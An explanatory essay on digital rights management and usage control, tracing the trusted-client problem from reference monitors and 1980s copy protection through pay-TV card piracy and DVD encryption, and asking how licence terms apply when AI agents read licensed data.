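# Digital rights management, usage control and the trusted-client problem

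## Why control is hard to keep once data has been handed over

Digital rights management (DRM) encrypts content such as films, music or documents and lets people use it only as an attached licence allows. The licence is a machine-readable file that lists the permitted uses and arrives with the key that unlocks the content. The first such systems date from the 1980s. From about 2000, computer scientists developed the idea into a more general theory called usage control, in which authorization also covers what happens to data during and after access. Both need a program on the recipient's machine that restricts the recipient on the sender's behalf, and people have repeatedly broken such programs. The subject is current again because companies now use AI agents, in which a language model decides which actions to take, to read data that belongs to others.

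### Access control and control after release

Access control determines who may open which data, and under what circumstances. For example, a company's file server checks a user's name against a list before opening a folder. The server checks only when the user makes the request, so this doesn't restrict what the user does with the file afterwards. Usage control is supposed to do that. Etalle, Pretschner and colleagues give "do not disseminate" and "delete after thirty days" as typical rules in *Dagstuhl Seminar 10141*, a summary of a 2010 research meeting.

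Most businesses have no such rules, or no means of enforcing them. Companies typically protect the data they exchange with access control alone, according to the International Data Spaces Association's *Data Usage Control Technologies* (2020), so recipients can alter, copy and share it freely once they have it. Often the provider doesn't mind. Park and Sandhu's *Towards Usage Control Models* (2002) gives the example of a bank, which doesn't care what a customer does with a saved statement as long as its own account records are safe. Losing control becomes a problem when the copy itself is what has value.

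Suppose a research firm licenses a market report to a customer who may read it five times, may not pass it on, and must delete it after 30 days. The firm can use access control to check on its own server that the customer has paid before it sends the report. The other terms apply after the report has left the server. Enforcing the limit of five requires a count that is kept from one reading to the next. The ban on passing the report on covers every way the text might leave the customer's hands, including a photograph of the screen. Deletion is an obligation, something a recipient must do because of an access, and it falls due when the customer may have no further dealings with the firm. *Distributed Usage Control* (Pretschner, Hilty and Basin, 2006) uses very similar rules as examples, including a 30-day limit on storage and a limit of three copies.

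Here, the research firm is the policy owner, the party whose rules should apply. The customer is the operator, the party who runs the machine where those rules should apply and controls it, either physically or as its administrator. In much of computer security, one organisation is both policy owner and operator, and the classic account of how a computer enforces rules assumes this.

### The reference monitor

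*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) was written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson worried about a malicious user who already has legitimate access to the system and writes a program to get round its controls. The study proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by any program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what is authorised. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or device, where each cell holds the permitted actions, such as read or write.

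A reference monitor has to meet three requirements, and Anderson gives a reason for each:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that a user can alter protects nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs escape the check, they become part of the security mechanism themselves, and they must then be tamper-proof and open to full analysis too.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

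These conditions are demanding even on a machine that the policy owner controls. The study applied them to a commercial computer of the time, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But programs called the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off, so the system did not always invoke the monitor. If the supervisor is itself treated as the monitor, then the monitor and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

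The study also lists the conditions that the concept assumes but does not provide: the system has positively identified every user, physical security protects the machine, its storage media and its terminals, communications are safe, and the hardware works. An Air Force computing centre can arrange all this with guards, locks and cleared staff.

### What changes on the recipient's machine

The research firm could keep the market report on its own server and show it to the customer a page at a time. The component that counts the readings would be a server-side reference monitor. It could refuse a sixth reading and withdraw the report after 30 days, but it could not control anything the customer had already copied from the screen. If the customer needs a copy to keep, the firm has to send a viewer program with the encrypted file and rely on the viewer to count readings, block copying and delete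 the report. The viewer is a client-side reference monitor. The security literature also calls it a trusted client, meaning a device or program that the user holds but that the provider relies on to restrict that user. "Trusted" means only that the provider's rules fail if the client fails, whether or not the client is trustworthy.

All three requirements become harder to meet. Zhang, Seifert and Sandhu, in *Security Enforcement Model for Distributed Usage Control* (2008), call them relatively easy to achieve in closed systems, then list what a policy owner needs to be sure of once the monitor runs elsewhere: the facts that go into each decision are authentic, the decision is correct, the monitor actually enforces it, and every access passes through the monitor. For the market report, the first condition is already hard to meet. The viewer needs to know the date and how often the customer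 has opened the file, and it gets both from a machine the customer controls. If the viewer takes the date from the computer's clock, the customer can set the clock back. If it keeps its count on the disk, the customer can copy the disk before the first reading and restore it after the fifth to reset the count.

The customer can also tamper with the viewer itself. Frantzen (2000) wrote in *Trusted process on an untrusted machine?*, a post to a security mailing list, that a hostile user has complete access to memory, stack and register values. Such a user can also record the traffic between the client and its server and build a false client that authenticates in the same way but leaves out the unwanted behaviour. Frantzen's example was a program that displayed advertisements, but a false viewer without a counter would work the same way.

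Usage control also requires every access to pass through the monitor. The *Overview* of distributed data usage control by a research group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) points out that a picture downloaded from the internet exists on the computer in at least four forms, as network packets, an object in the browser's page, a grid of pixels and a cache file. A rule about the picture has to cover them all. A monitor inside the viewer cannot detect what other programs do with the screen image or with temporary files. A monitor in the operating system can detect more, but it usually cannot recognize actions such as "print" or "forward email". The TUM group therefore places monitors at several levels and tracks the flow of data between them. This improves coverage but increases the amount of software that somebody has to check.

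### Why encryption does not settle the matter

Encryption can protect secrets from eavesdroppers on a network, but it doesn't solve the problem of control when the attacker is the intended recipient. Doctorow (2004), in *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, starts from the usual case, in which a sender and a receiver share a key that the attacker lacks. In DRM, the attacker is also the recipient. The buyer of an encrypted film has to be able to watch it, so the seller must supply the encrypted film, the method of decryption and the key. A sequel, *DRM talk for HP research* (2005), adds the comparison with a credit card number sent to an online shop. Encryption protects the number in transit but does not restrict what the shop does with it after it arrives.

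Encrypting the download of the market report stops a competitor who taps the line from reading it, but does not limit what the customer can do with it. DRM also keeps the file encrypted on the customer's disk, so a stranger who gets hold of it without the licence cannot read it. The customer, however, has a right to five readings, and the viewer must decrypt the text for each one. The key therefore has to be on the customer's machine, whether openly in memory, disguised within the program's code or inside a chip. Zhang and colleagues note that, in usage control generally, cryptography alone cannot protect a key while a program is using it, and malicious software can take the key from memory or local storage.

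Doctorow, who worked for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, drew the sweeping conclusion that DRM systems do not work. Schneier (2000), in *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software*, had already said much the same of any software meant to restrict the user of a general-purpose computer. The premise about the key is hard to dispute, but the conclusion also requires that recipients can extract the key with no more effort or money than they are willing to spend. That depends on how a particular system hides the key and on what the content is worth. A customer who only wants the figures in a market report may not bother with the key, since photographing the pages is easier.

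A policy owner that cannot prevent a breach may still be able to detect it. Pretschner and colleagues separate the duties that a provider can control, through a mechanism on the recipient's side, from those it can only observe. They compare observation to cameras at traffic lights, which do not stop drivers from running a red light but allow the police to fine those who do. The research firm might put a different watermark in each customer's copy, trace a leak to its source and sue. Deletion is harder to verify, because technical means may show that the delete command ran but not that no copy remains. Etalle and colleagues also ask whether deletion requires removing the file's entry from the disk's index, overwriting the file many times, or destroying the backups as well. The provider has only the customer's promise for duties it can neither control nor observe.

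### The same report read by an AI agent

Suppose the customer leaves the reading to an AI agent. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) cites a common definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The language model only produces text. A separate program, the agent runtime (many engineers say "harness"), calls the model in a loop, holds its instructions and memory, and carries out its tool calls. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on managing what agents read, describes this loop. The model works from a context window, the text it can take into account at one time, and generates text until it requests a tool, for instance to open a file. The runtime intercepts the request, runs the tool and appends the result to the context. The model then continues from the longer context, and the cycle repeats.

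The customer, who runs the agent runtime, is still the operator, and the research firm is still the policy owner. (*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) uses the similar term "data policy owner" for the party responsible for a data source.) However, it becomes unclear how the licence terms apply.

Someone at the customer's office asks the agent how the company's prices compare with the rest of the market. The model requests the report, and the runtime opens it and puts the full text into the context. The runtime opens the file only once, but it sends the whole context to the model again after each further tool call. If the task takes another twenty steps, the model processes the report twenty more times. Whoever wrote "five times" was thinking of a person at a screen and had no reason to decide which of these events should count.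 Agents also keep material between sessions. The *Memorix* paper mentions snapshots of files they have read, intermediate results and tool outputs, all of which later sessions frequently read again. If an agent opens such a snapshot the following week, it uses the report without opening the licensed file, so a counter attached to that file would not record this use.

The ban on passing the report on has similar gaps. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) includes among a runtime's tasks merging results from sub-agents, which are further agents that take on part of a job. A sub-agent that receives three pages to summarise is arguably a new recipient. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the report goes to another company as soon as it enters the context. Millstone and colleagues observe that a person opens a record and chooses what to carry elsewhere, whereas an agent can copy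 every record it can reach straight into its context. This makes little difference with a single report, but an agent with a subscription to the firm's whole archive could take in all of it in a day without anyone deciding to copy anything.

After 30 days the customer would have to find the file, the snapshots, any notes in the agent's memory, and the session log, which holds every message, tool call and result. Even an honest customer could miss one.

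A licence can be written into an agent's instructions, but whether the agent follows it can depend on the runtime. In the *Memorix* paper, Zhang and colleagues delivered the same file of rules to coding agents in eight ways, on nine tasks that each depended on one rule, with four runs of each. In Anthropic's Claude Code, three of the rules held in all twelve runs when the file was named CLAUDE.md and in none when it was named AGENTS.md, because Claude Code ignores a file of that name. In another task, the file stated in ordinary language which rule took priority, and no runtime produced a result that respected that priority. These were coding rules that nobody was trying to evade, so the experiment doesn't test what a dishonest operator would do, but it shows that the same written rule can hold or fail depending on a setting the operator chooses.

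The example raises two questions. The first is how publishers and broadcasters came to depend on programs and devices in their customers' hands, and what happened when those customers did not want to be restricted. The second is whether an agent runtime that someone else runs is a trusted client in the same sense. A research firm that sends its report to a customer's agent may have the same problem that film studios had with DVD players, or the way agents work may give the policy owner some control that the studios lacked.

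## The first rights-management systems, 1980s to 1998

### Copy protection for software

Software companies were the first to try to control copies after a sale. According to *Copyright and DRM* (2020), a chapter of a security engineering textbook, there was little to protect until the 1960s, because hardware makers gave software away or users shared what they had written. Once firms began selling the same package to many customers, some programs checked the serial number of the computer's processor and others contained a time bomb. The chapter gives a first-hand account of a stock-control program that, in 1981, showed a fault number every few months and told the user to phone technical support. The number was an encrypted form of the licence's serial number. Callers from the company that held the licence got a password that kept the program running for another few months, and other callers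 got a visit from a salesperson. A customer who understood the scheme could easily have defeated it, but usually a junior clerk saw the message and phoned.

The microcomputers of the late 1970s had no processor serial numbers, and they created a mass market of buyers who needed no technical support. In 1976 Bill Gates complained in an open letter that fewer than a tenth of microcomputer users had paid Microsoft for its BASIC. By 1983 software producers put their losses from illegal copying at up to 30 percent of profits, as Euchner (1983), in *Software Producers Seeking Ways To Curb Illegal Copying by School Systems, Others*, reported. Sellers needed some way to tell a paying customer's machine from any other, and they tried several:

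- A dongle is a small device that plugs into the computer. The program sends it a query and runs only if the right answer comes back.
- Some programs marked a sector of the hard disk as damaged and stored essential code there. Standard copying tools skip damaged sectors, so the copy would not work. Others required an original floppy disk with an odd format, or even with holes that a laser had burned in it.
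- A licence server, which appeared in 1988, acts as a dongle for a whole company network. It can, for example, let twenty machines run a program at once.
- A product from 1989 took a fingerprint of the machine from its extension cards, memory and printer, and told the user to phone a helpline if these changed too much.

An attacker can defeat most of these defences with a debugger, a programmer's tool that runs a program step by step and shows what each instruction does. The attacker finds every place where the program calls its copy-protection routine, removes those calls and saves the result. The program then runs without the dongle, however hard the dongle is to copy. Hobbyists did this for sport and competed to publish unprotected versions as soon as a product came out. Even people with a licence often used these versions, because they were easier to back up and often more reliable.

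The attack fails if the protected part does work that the program needs, and some expensive dongles carried out a critical part of the computation themselves. Few sellers of cheap software would pay for such hardware. From the late 1980s, games makers moved to consoles with their own cartridges, makers of costly design software moved to licence servers, and most mass-market vendors gave up technical protection. Such protection got in the way of backups, and dongles interfered with one another. IBM had already decided in 1969 to rely on the law, because it believed technical measures would burden customers without stopping clever thieves.

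### Originator control

Intelligence agencies had different reasons for wanting to control documents after release. A directive of the US Director of Central Intelligence allows recipients to pass on a document marked ORCON ("originator control") only with the issuer's approval. *Originator Control in Usage Control*, by Park and Sandhu, applies the same rule to any new document that includes the original. The research firm's ban on passing on its market report would be the same kind of rule if the firm were willing to grant exceptions.

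Originator control requires restrictions that follow copies and that only the originator can change, reader by reader. Neither of the two standard access policies in computing meets both requirements. Under discretionary access control, the owner of a file decides who may open it, but a recipient who makes a copy often owns that copy and can open it to others. Mandatory access control carries restrictions over to copies and extracts, but it applies the same policy to everyone, so an author can't make an exception for one reader.

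Researchers automated this with an access list that recipients cannot edit. When one reader wants to share a document with another, a central authority checks the second reader against the list. The authority is a server-side reference monitor. Park and Sandhu point out that this approach works only within a single control domain, where one authority governs every user's access. Once the document reaches an organisation that runs its own computers, the marking is only an instruction, as it was on paper.

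### Superdistribution

Ryoichi Mori, a Japanese engineer, proposed putting the controlling authority inside each customer's computer. History of Information's *Ryooichi Mori Invents Early Form of Digital Rights Management* dates the invention to 1983. According to Kaschte's *Superdistribution* (2005), a seminar presentation on a paper by Mori and Masaji Kawahara, Mori later called the invention superdistribution and built prototypes in 1986 and 1989.

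The American programmer Brad Cox explained the reasoning to English-speaking readers in *Super Distribution and Electronic Objects* (1992). He argued that a program cannot detect how often it has been copied but can easily count how often it runs, so sellers should let people copy software freely and charge for use. Cox compared this to radio, where stations often receive records free but pay fees to play them. Societies collect these fees on behalf of songwriters and music publishers.

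Mori's design distributed the software in encrypted form, with terms and fees its owner had set. Xu's *Superdistribution*, another seminar presentation, summarises the 1990 paper by Mori and Kawahara, in which every computer contains an "S-box", a hardware module with its own microprocessor, memory and clock. The S-box holds the key that deciphers the software. Encryption makes the debugger attack harder because nobody can read the program or remove its metering calls until the S-box has deciphered it. An attacker therefore has to extract either the key or the deciphered code from the module.

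In the prototype Cox described, a chip in a Macintosh expansion slot counted each use of the software and stored the counts in tamper-proof memory. About once a month, the computer would send them to a billing organisation, for example by modem. Before running, the software checked that the chip was present and that the user had reported and paid for earlier use.

All this assumes that the owner of the computer cannot open the module. Mori and Kawahara proposed covering it with layers of memory cells that act as detectors, spaced as little as three thousandths of a millimetre apart. The module writes a random value into a cell, reads it back, and does the same with the opposite value. If either value comes back changed, the module repeats the test several times to rule out a passing fault and then tests the neighbouring cells. If the number of faulty cells exceeds a threshold, it treats the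 damage as an attack.

Superdistribution also depended on everybody's computer having the module. Cox listed this as one of the main obstacles, along with the privacy problem of a usage meter in every machine. In 1997 Mori and Kawahara explained why nobody had yet put the system into practice.

### DigiBox

A program can call a metering chip as it runs, but a newspaper article needs another program to apply the rules to it. Sibert, Bernstein and Van Wie (1995), in *The DigiBox*, noted that licence managers had worked for some valuable software but had limited success with other content. Encrypted network connections protected data only until it arrived. The three worked for Electronic Publishing Resources, later InterTrust, and their solution was an encrypted container that could hold any kind of digital content together with the rules for using it.

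The rules come in control sets, which are cryptographically tied to particular items. A control set might require the user to pay the author one dollar per use, and a distributor who repackages the item can add a fee or a reporting requirement. Controls can travel with the content or separately. Suppose one container holds the market report and a price database, but a control set only for the report. The customer can read the report on those terms but cannot use the database. If a second container then brings a control set for the database and a cheaper one for the report, the customer can use the database and choose either set of terms for the report.

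To open a container, the receiving machine has to rebuild its transport key from two parts:

transport key = part in the container ⊕ part on the machine

The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or, which combines the two parts bit by bit so that neither reveals the key on its own. The part in the container is encrypted. The machine's protected storage holds the key for decrypting it, along with the other part, which is the same on every machine able to process that container. The transport key opens the container's header, and further keys inside open the content. Splitting the key protects against a leak of one part, but an attacker who can read all of a machine's protected storage can open any container that machine can open.

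Sibert and colleagues acknowledged that their system's security was "only as strong as the tamper-resistance of the local processing environment". They preferred a single tamper-resistant package containing a processor, memory and keys, but such packages were not widely available in 1995. Weighing the cost of security against losses, they accepted a version in ordinary software in the meantime, because much content was of low value and fraud between businesses was less likely and easier to tolerate.

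### Stefik's trusted systems

Mark Stefik worked on the same problem at PARC, Xerox's research centre. The writer John Perry Barlow had argued that anything put into a digital bottle would leak. In *Shifting the Possible*, Stefik (1996) replied that technology could give publishers more control than they had over paper. This control would come from trusted systems, machines that "can be relied on to follow certain rules". If the user has no right to copy a work, a trusted system does not copy it and shows an error message.

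Before one trusted system sends a work to another, it has to check that the other is genuine. Stefik's method uses public-key cryptography. Each machine has a public key that anyone may know and a secret private key, and only the private key can decrypt a message encrypted with the public one. The buyer's machine first presents a certificate from a registry, perhaps one run by a publishers' association, that contains its public key. Since somebody might have copied the certificate, the seller's machine encrypts a random one-time message with that public key and sends it over. The buyer's machine proves that it has the matching private key by decrypting the message and sending it back. The two machines then agree on temporary keys for the transfer.

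This exchange proves that the buyer's machine has the right private key, but not that the machine still follows the rules. If the owner has extracted the key and put it into a program that ignores the rules, that program will pass the same test.

The rules travel with the work, and Stefik distinguished between copying, transferring and lending. Copying a work creates another usable copy. Transferring it deletes the original once the new copy is complete, as when somebody gives away a book. During a loan, both machines hold the file, but the lender's copy stays locked until an agreed date. Each machine has a clock, so on that date the borrower's copy stops working and the lender's starts again without any message between them. A loan therefore depends on the accuracy of a clock in the borrower's possession.

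Colleagues objected that the scheme did not allow for backups. This perplexed Stefik at first, because a customer could back up a work, sell the original, restore the backup and repeat the process. The solution was an encrypted backup that carried only the right to be restored. A publisher might issue three tickets for restoring it. After the third, the machine would need approval from the publisher's server, which could deny it if there had been too many requests for the same copy.

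Stefik and Xerox wrote these distinctions into a formal language, the Digital Property Rights Language. Xerox's *The Digital Property Rights Language* (1998), the manual for the language's second version, lists rights to play, print, copy, transfer, loan, extract and embed, among others. Each right can have a time limit, a fee and a condition on who may use it. A licence grants only the rights it lists, but a listed right lasts indefinitely if the publisher omits a time limit. The language became the basis of XrML, a later language whose main rival was ODRL.

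A condition could refer only to facts a machine can check. The language could not express "play for educational purposes", although a publisher could require a certificate showing that the user was a student. Stefik acknowledged that this shifted power to publishers. American copyright law allows some copying without permission as fair use, and courts settle disputes over what qualifies. A trusted system blocks the copying in advance, so a court never gets to decide whether it was fair use.

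A licence could also require a minimum security level from the receiving machine. Xerox wrote that the machine had "boundaries of trust", which might contain, for example, unaltered program code, data files that nobody else can open, and uncompromised hardware. In the manual, Xerox left others to specify how a machine should achieve this.

### The licence architecture

*The Long March to Interoperable Digital Rights Management* (Koenen, Lacy and colleagues, 2004) describes an arrangement common to many commercial systems. A packaging service encrypts the content, a licensing service issues the rules and keys, and a program on the customer's machine applies the rules. Microsoft's Windows Media Rights Management, an early version for songs and films, worked as follows, according to *Copyright and DRM*. The steps marked "client" take place on the customer's computer and depend on the software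 there to apply the rules.

1. The store encrypts each item with a content key and puts the encrypted file on a media server.
2. The customer's copy of Windows Media Player generates a public and a private key. A component known as the "individualized blackbox" disguises the private key and hides it in a file. (Client)
3. The customer requests a licence, which may involve payment or registration. Sometimes the player obtains one in the background without the customer noticing.
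4. A licence server writes a licence with the item's identifier, a seed for the key and a rights statement, for instance how many times the customer may play the item and whether they may burn it to a CD. It encrypts the licence with the player's public key, so that other players cannot use it.
5. When the customer presses play, the player checks the rights statement. (Client)
6. If the statement permits playing, the blackbox uses the hidden private key to recover the content key. (Client)
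7. The player decrypts the item, plays it and updates any count, without letting the customer save the decrypted version. (Client)

The design separates the file from the licence, much as pay-TV companies separated the broadcast signal from the smartcards that unlocked it. The store encrypts each film once, and only the small licence differs between customers. Every buyer's file therefore opens with the same content key, so a customer who extracts the key could pass it to anyone who has the encrypted film.

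Safavi-Naini and Sheppard (2010), in *Digital Rights Management*, divide the client into a decision point and an enforcement point. The decision point checks that a recognised issuer has signed the licence, that the licence permits the action and that its conditions are met. Only then may the enforcement point retrieve the key. Somebody with a debugger can look for the key, or can alter the decision point so that it approves every request, which is an old attack on copy protection. Microsoft's blackbox was meant to make both attacks difficult through obscurity. People reverse-engineered it from time to time, and Microsoft replaced it through Windows updates.

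The research firm's terms for the market report might look like this as a licence:

```
LICENCE
  issuer:       research firm
  work:         market report (encrypted file)
  viewer:       the customer's viewer, named by its public key
  content key:  encrypted with that public key

  GRANT view
    tickets:    5, one used up per reading     [client]
    expires:    30 days after issue            [client]

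  DUTY delete
    due:        30 days after issue            [client]

  Not listed, so not granted:
    print, copy, transfer, loan                [client]

  signature:    research firm
```

The signature stops the customer from changing the five to a fifty in the licence, but the customer can still tamper with the viewer's counter or the computer's clock.

The Xerox language has no counterpart to the deletion duty, since it treats deletion as something the user may do. A publisher using it would let the right to view expire and leave the encrypted file on the disk. Stefik likewise allowed a borrower's machine to keep an expired file as long as nobody could read it. Ending access this way is easier to enforce than deletion, but it protects the report only while the key remains inaccessible.

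Encryption partly enforces the ban on passing on the report. If the customer sends the encrypted file and the licence to a competitor, the competitor's viewer has a different private key and cannot open them. Once the text is decrypted, the ban depends on a viewer that blocks printing and saving. Xerox relied on copyright law to deal with photographs of the screen.

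## How pay-TV cards and DVD players were broken, 1990 to 2003

Satellite broadcasters separated content from keys well before Microsoft did. From the late 1980s, they sent the same scrambled signal to everyone and gave each subscriber a card that supplied the keys. Pirates forged the cards for profit, and the broadcasters fought them for most of the 1990s, eventually with some success. The film studios chose a different scheme for the DVD, which reached American shops in 1997. That scheme failed within three years and never recovered.

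### The set-top box and the card

The pay-TV systems of the 1970s used analogue tricks such as occasionally inverting the picture. According to *Copyright and DRM*, anyone with an oscilloscope and some persistence could undo them. The next generation still broadcast an analogue picture but controlled subscriptions digitally. The station scrambled the picture and mixed control messages into the signal. The viewer's set-top box unscrambled the picture with keys from a smartcard, a plastic card with a small processor and memory. The unscrambling hardware was expensive, so it went into a mass-produced chip with a long life. The secrets went into the card, which the station could replace for a few dollars. The broadcaster was the policy owner, the viewer was the operator, and the card was the central part of the trusted client.

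British Sky Broadcasting (Sky) used a system called VideoCrypt. As Kuhn (1996), in *Some technical details about Videocrypt*, explained, it cut each line of the picture at one of 256 points and swapped the two pieces. The box needed the cut points to put the lines back together, and it got them in four steps:

1. Several times a second, the station sends a 32-byte message in the first, invisible lines of the television signal.
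2. The box passes these messages to the card.
3. About every 2.5 seconds, the card runs a secret calculation and returns a 60-bit number, the control word.
4. The box feeds the control word into a number generator, which produces the cut points for the next 2.5 seconds.

*Copyright and DRM* gives the card's calculation as:

CW = MAC(K; ECM₁, ECM₂, ECM₃, ECM₄)

The card computes the control word (CW) from each entitlement control message (ECM), using a master key (K) stored in the card. It does this with a message authentication code (MAC), a function whose result nobody can work out without the key. The station does the same calculation with the same key, so it knows which cut points the box will use.

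Broadcasters also use entitlement management messages to change what a particular card can unlock. VideoCrypt put both kinds of information into the same 32 bytes. A message could contain card numbers, a command such as "deactivate Sky Movies", and a digital signature to stop outsiders from forging commands.

The signal could carry about ten messages a second. At that rate, sending a separate permission to each of five million subscribers would take nearly six days. Stations therefore mostly sent refusals, and a card kept working until it received one.

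### How viewers and pirates got round the card

All VideoCrypt cards on the same channel returned the same control words at the same moment. A subscriber could put a PC between the card and the box, record the control words during a programme, and publish them. In his slides *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems*, Kuhn calls this common practice and gives an episode of Star Trek as an example. People without a card taped the scrambled broadcast, downloaded the file, and had a PC supply the control words as the tape played. An hour of television needs 1,440 control words, only about 11 kilobytes in total. New cards could not fix this, because the weakness was in the exchange between card and box. The attack did broadcasters little harm, though, because few viewers wanted to buy or build the adapter that connected a PC to the box.

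Other hobbyists used blockers, which filtered out any message addressed to their card. They could then cancel their subscription and keep watching, because the deactivation message never reached the card.

Somebody bought a second-hand PC and recovered one broadcaster's complete subscriber management system, including its master keys, from the deleted files on the disk. Enthusiasts then wrote software that did everything a genuine card did except respond to commands to deactivate.

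An attacker could even unscramble the picture without the keys. Neighbouring lines of a picture are nearly identical, so a computer can try all 256 cut points and keep the one that makes two lines match best. In 1995 Kuhn needed a university supercomputer to do this in real time, but by 2000 a PC was enough. The method reduced picture quality. If it had been affordable and produced a good picture in 1990, no card could have protected the signal.

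Cloned cards were the serious commercial problem. In early 1993 someone obtained the secret calculations of several VideoCrypt stations. Kuhn did not know whether the card manufacturer, News Datacom, had leaked them or someone had read them out of a card. Most of the stations used the same algorithm with different 32-byte key tables. A clone was a small circuit board with a cheap microcontroller that performed only this calculation. It had no deactivation software, so it kept working whatever commands the station sent.

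Commercial pirates later opened genuine cards and read the chips with microscopic probes. Many sold their copies by mail order from Ireland, where the industry had lost a lawsuit against a pirate. By mid-1995, Sky was losing 5 percent of its revenue to pirate cards.

### How the broadcasters fought back

Sky could change the secret by sending every subscriber a new card. It switched to a new calculation on 18 May 1994 and again on 31 October 1995, and all the clones stopped working each time. But a card cost several dollars, and a subscription usually brought in less than $20 a month, so broadcasters did not want to replace cards more than once a year. Pirates were often selling copies of the new card within months. The broadcasters needed a way to disable clones without replacing the genuine cards.

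Sky first tried to shut down clone cards by exploiting their bugs. Clone software left out so much that it reacted to certain odd messages differently from a genuine card. Sky sent such messages several times in 1993 and 1995, but the pirates easily found and corrected the bugs.

Broadcasters also sent messages containing code that the card ran. The code could read the card's memory or jump into obscure parts of its built-in program, and the result went into the control word. A clone with a different processor or slightly different timing produced the wrong control word, so the picture stayed scrambled. *Copyright and DRM* counts this among the more effective measures because it upgraded cards already in people's homes. But Kuhn wrote that such surprises worked for only a few days and that more flexible key management should replace them. Even so, losing the picture for a few days might make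 someone regret buying a pirate card.

*DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (The Register, 2001) describes a more elaborate attack by the American broadcaster DirecTV. In the 1990s DirecTV broadcast a program that searched its cards for altered code and damaged any card that contained it. Hackers responded by making altered cards read-only. DirecTV then sent a few bytes of data to every card and reprogrammed the set-top boxes to reject cards that lacked them. Hackers had to add the bytes by hand or make their cards writable again. By November 2000 DirecTV had sent 63 such updates, and hackers had realised that the bytes together formed a program.

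DirecTV activated the program on 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl. It wrote an endless loop into a write-once part of the card's memory. By one estimate in Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game*, this affected 75 to 80 percent of hacked cards. PCs that imitated a card reportedly kept working, and dozens of websites were soon selling workarounds. A DirecTV spokesman told the Los Angeles Business Journal that the measure was "a short-term solution".

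### Eurocrypt's key tree

None of this took back a leaked key. A broadcaster can send out a new master key, but if it encrypts that key with something every card knows, a pirate card with the same secrets can read it too. Encrypting it separately for each honest subscriber would take days. Eurocrypt, another European system, avoided both problems with a tree of keys. With eight cards, the tree looks like this:

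```
                      master key
                /                    \
         A (cards 1-4)          B (cards 5-8)
          /        \             /        \
      C (1-2)    D (3-4)     E (5-6)    F (7-8)
       /  \       /  \        /  \       /  \
      1    2     3    4      5    6     7    8
```

Every card holds its own key and all the keys on the path from there to the top. Card 3, for example, has its own key, D, A and the master key. If these turn up in pirate cards, the station has to replace D, A and the master key without letting card 3 learn the new ones. Five messages are enough:

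| New key in the message | Encrypted with | Cards that can read it |
|---|---|---|
| D | card 4's own key | 4 |
| A | C | 1, 2 |
| A | new D | 4 |
| master key | B | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| master key | new A | 1, 2, 4 |

Each level of the tree takes two messages, except the lowest, which takes one because only card 4 needs the new D. A tree with n levels therefore takes 2n − 1 messages, and it has room for 2ⁿ cards. Ten million cards need 24 levels, since 23 levels have room for only about 8.4 million, so the full change takes 2 × 24 − 1 = 47 messages. *Copyright and DRM* gives the number as fewer than fifty. At ten messages a second, the station could send the 47 messages in about five seconds, while ten million separate messages would take more than eleven days.

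The station still has to find out which card the pirates copied. If they put several subscribers' keys into each pirate card, the station has to find and revoke all of those keys.

Kuhn describes another scheme for limiting the damage. The broadcaster makes 300 keys, arranged in ten rows of thirty, and gives each card one key from every row. Suppose pirates open 20 cards. The chance that they know a given key is 1 − (29/30)²⁰, or about 49 percent. A genuine card becomes useless only if they know all ten of its keys, and the chance of that is:

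(1 − (29/30)²⁰)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0008

Out of ten million cards, the broadcaster would have to replace roughly 8,000. It could reach the others with keys the pirates do not have.

### Why pay-TV piracy declined

Card makers eventually built secret encryption algorithms into the chip's circuitry. Pirates then had to work out what thousands of logic gates did, rather than just read out the software with a probe. *Copyright and DRM* says this left only a handful of laboratories able to attack the cards, although its 2008 edition said a few dozen. The industry gave many of these laboratories consultancy deals and monitored the rest.

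Sky's series 10 card, introduced in 1995, contained a custom chip of this kind. According to *Frequently Answered Questions (FAQ) about Season7* (Kuhn, 2000), two commercial pirates, one in Ireland and one in Germany, reconstructed the chip's algorithm. The algorithm never became public, so hobbyists could not add it to the PC programs that had imitated earlier cards. Specialists also broke the series 11 and 12 cards and kept the results to themselves.

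The remaining commercial pirates were few enough for the industry to pursue one by one. Chris Cary, a British pirate, had a Canadian company reverse-engineer Sky's card for $105,000 and sold forgeries through a front company in Ireland, where forged cards were still legal. Sky's security consultants placed a spy in the Dublin sales office, and the spy photocopied enough documents to prove that Cary was running the business from Britain. The British authorities did not want to prosecute, so Sky brought a private prosecution and won. Cary then absconded from an open prison and used a dead person's passport to flee to New Zealand, where Sky's detectives found him. A European directive required member states to outlaw commercial card cloning by May 2000.

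With 5 percent of Sky's revenue going to pirates, $105,000 was a modest investment. Kuhn thought that pirates would reverse-engineer any security chip within weeks if they saw a million dollars of profit in it. Better chips made reverse-engineering more expensive and the threat of prison made it less attractive, so the cards did not have to be unbreakable. A system that lasts for years can still turn out to be cheap to break. Chaos Computer Club's *How Do I Crack Satellite and Cable Pay TV?* announces a talk about how one hacker used low-cost techniques on a North American system that had held for more than 15 years.

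### The Content Scramble System

The film studios worried that people would make perfect copies of digital discs, and they refused to release their best films on DVD without copy protection. In 1996 they adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS), which came from the electronics companies Matsushita and Toshiba. Its designers worked in a hurry. The system has three layers of keys:

- A title key encrypts the film.
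- A disk key encrypts the title key.
- Player keys encrypt the disk key. There were 409 of these, and every disc carried 409 encrypted copies of its disk key, one for each player key.

A player with any one player key could recover the disk key, then the title key, then the film. To get a player key, a manufacturer had to sign a licence and promise to hide the key from its customers.

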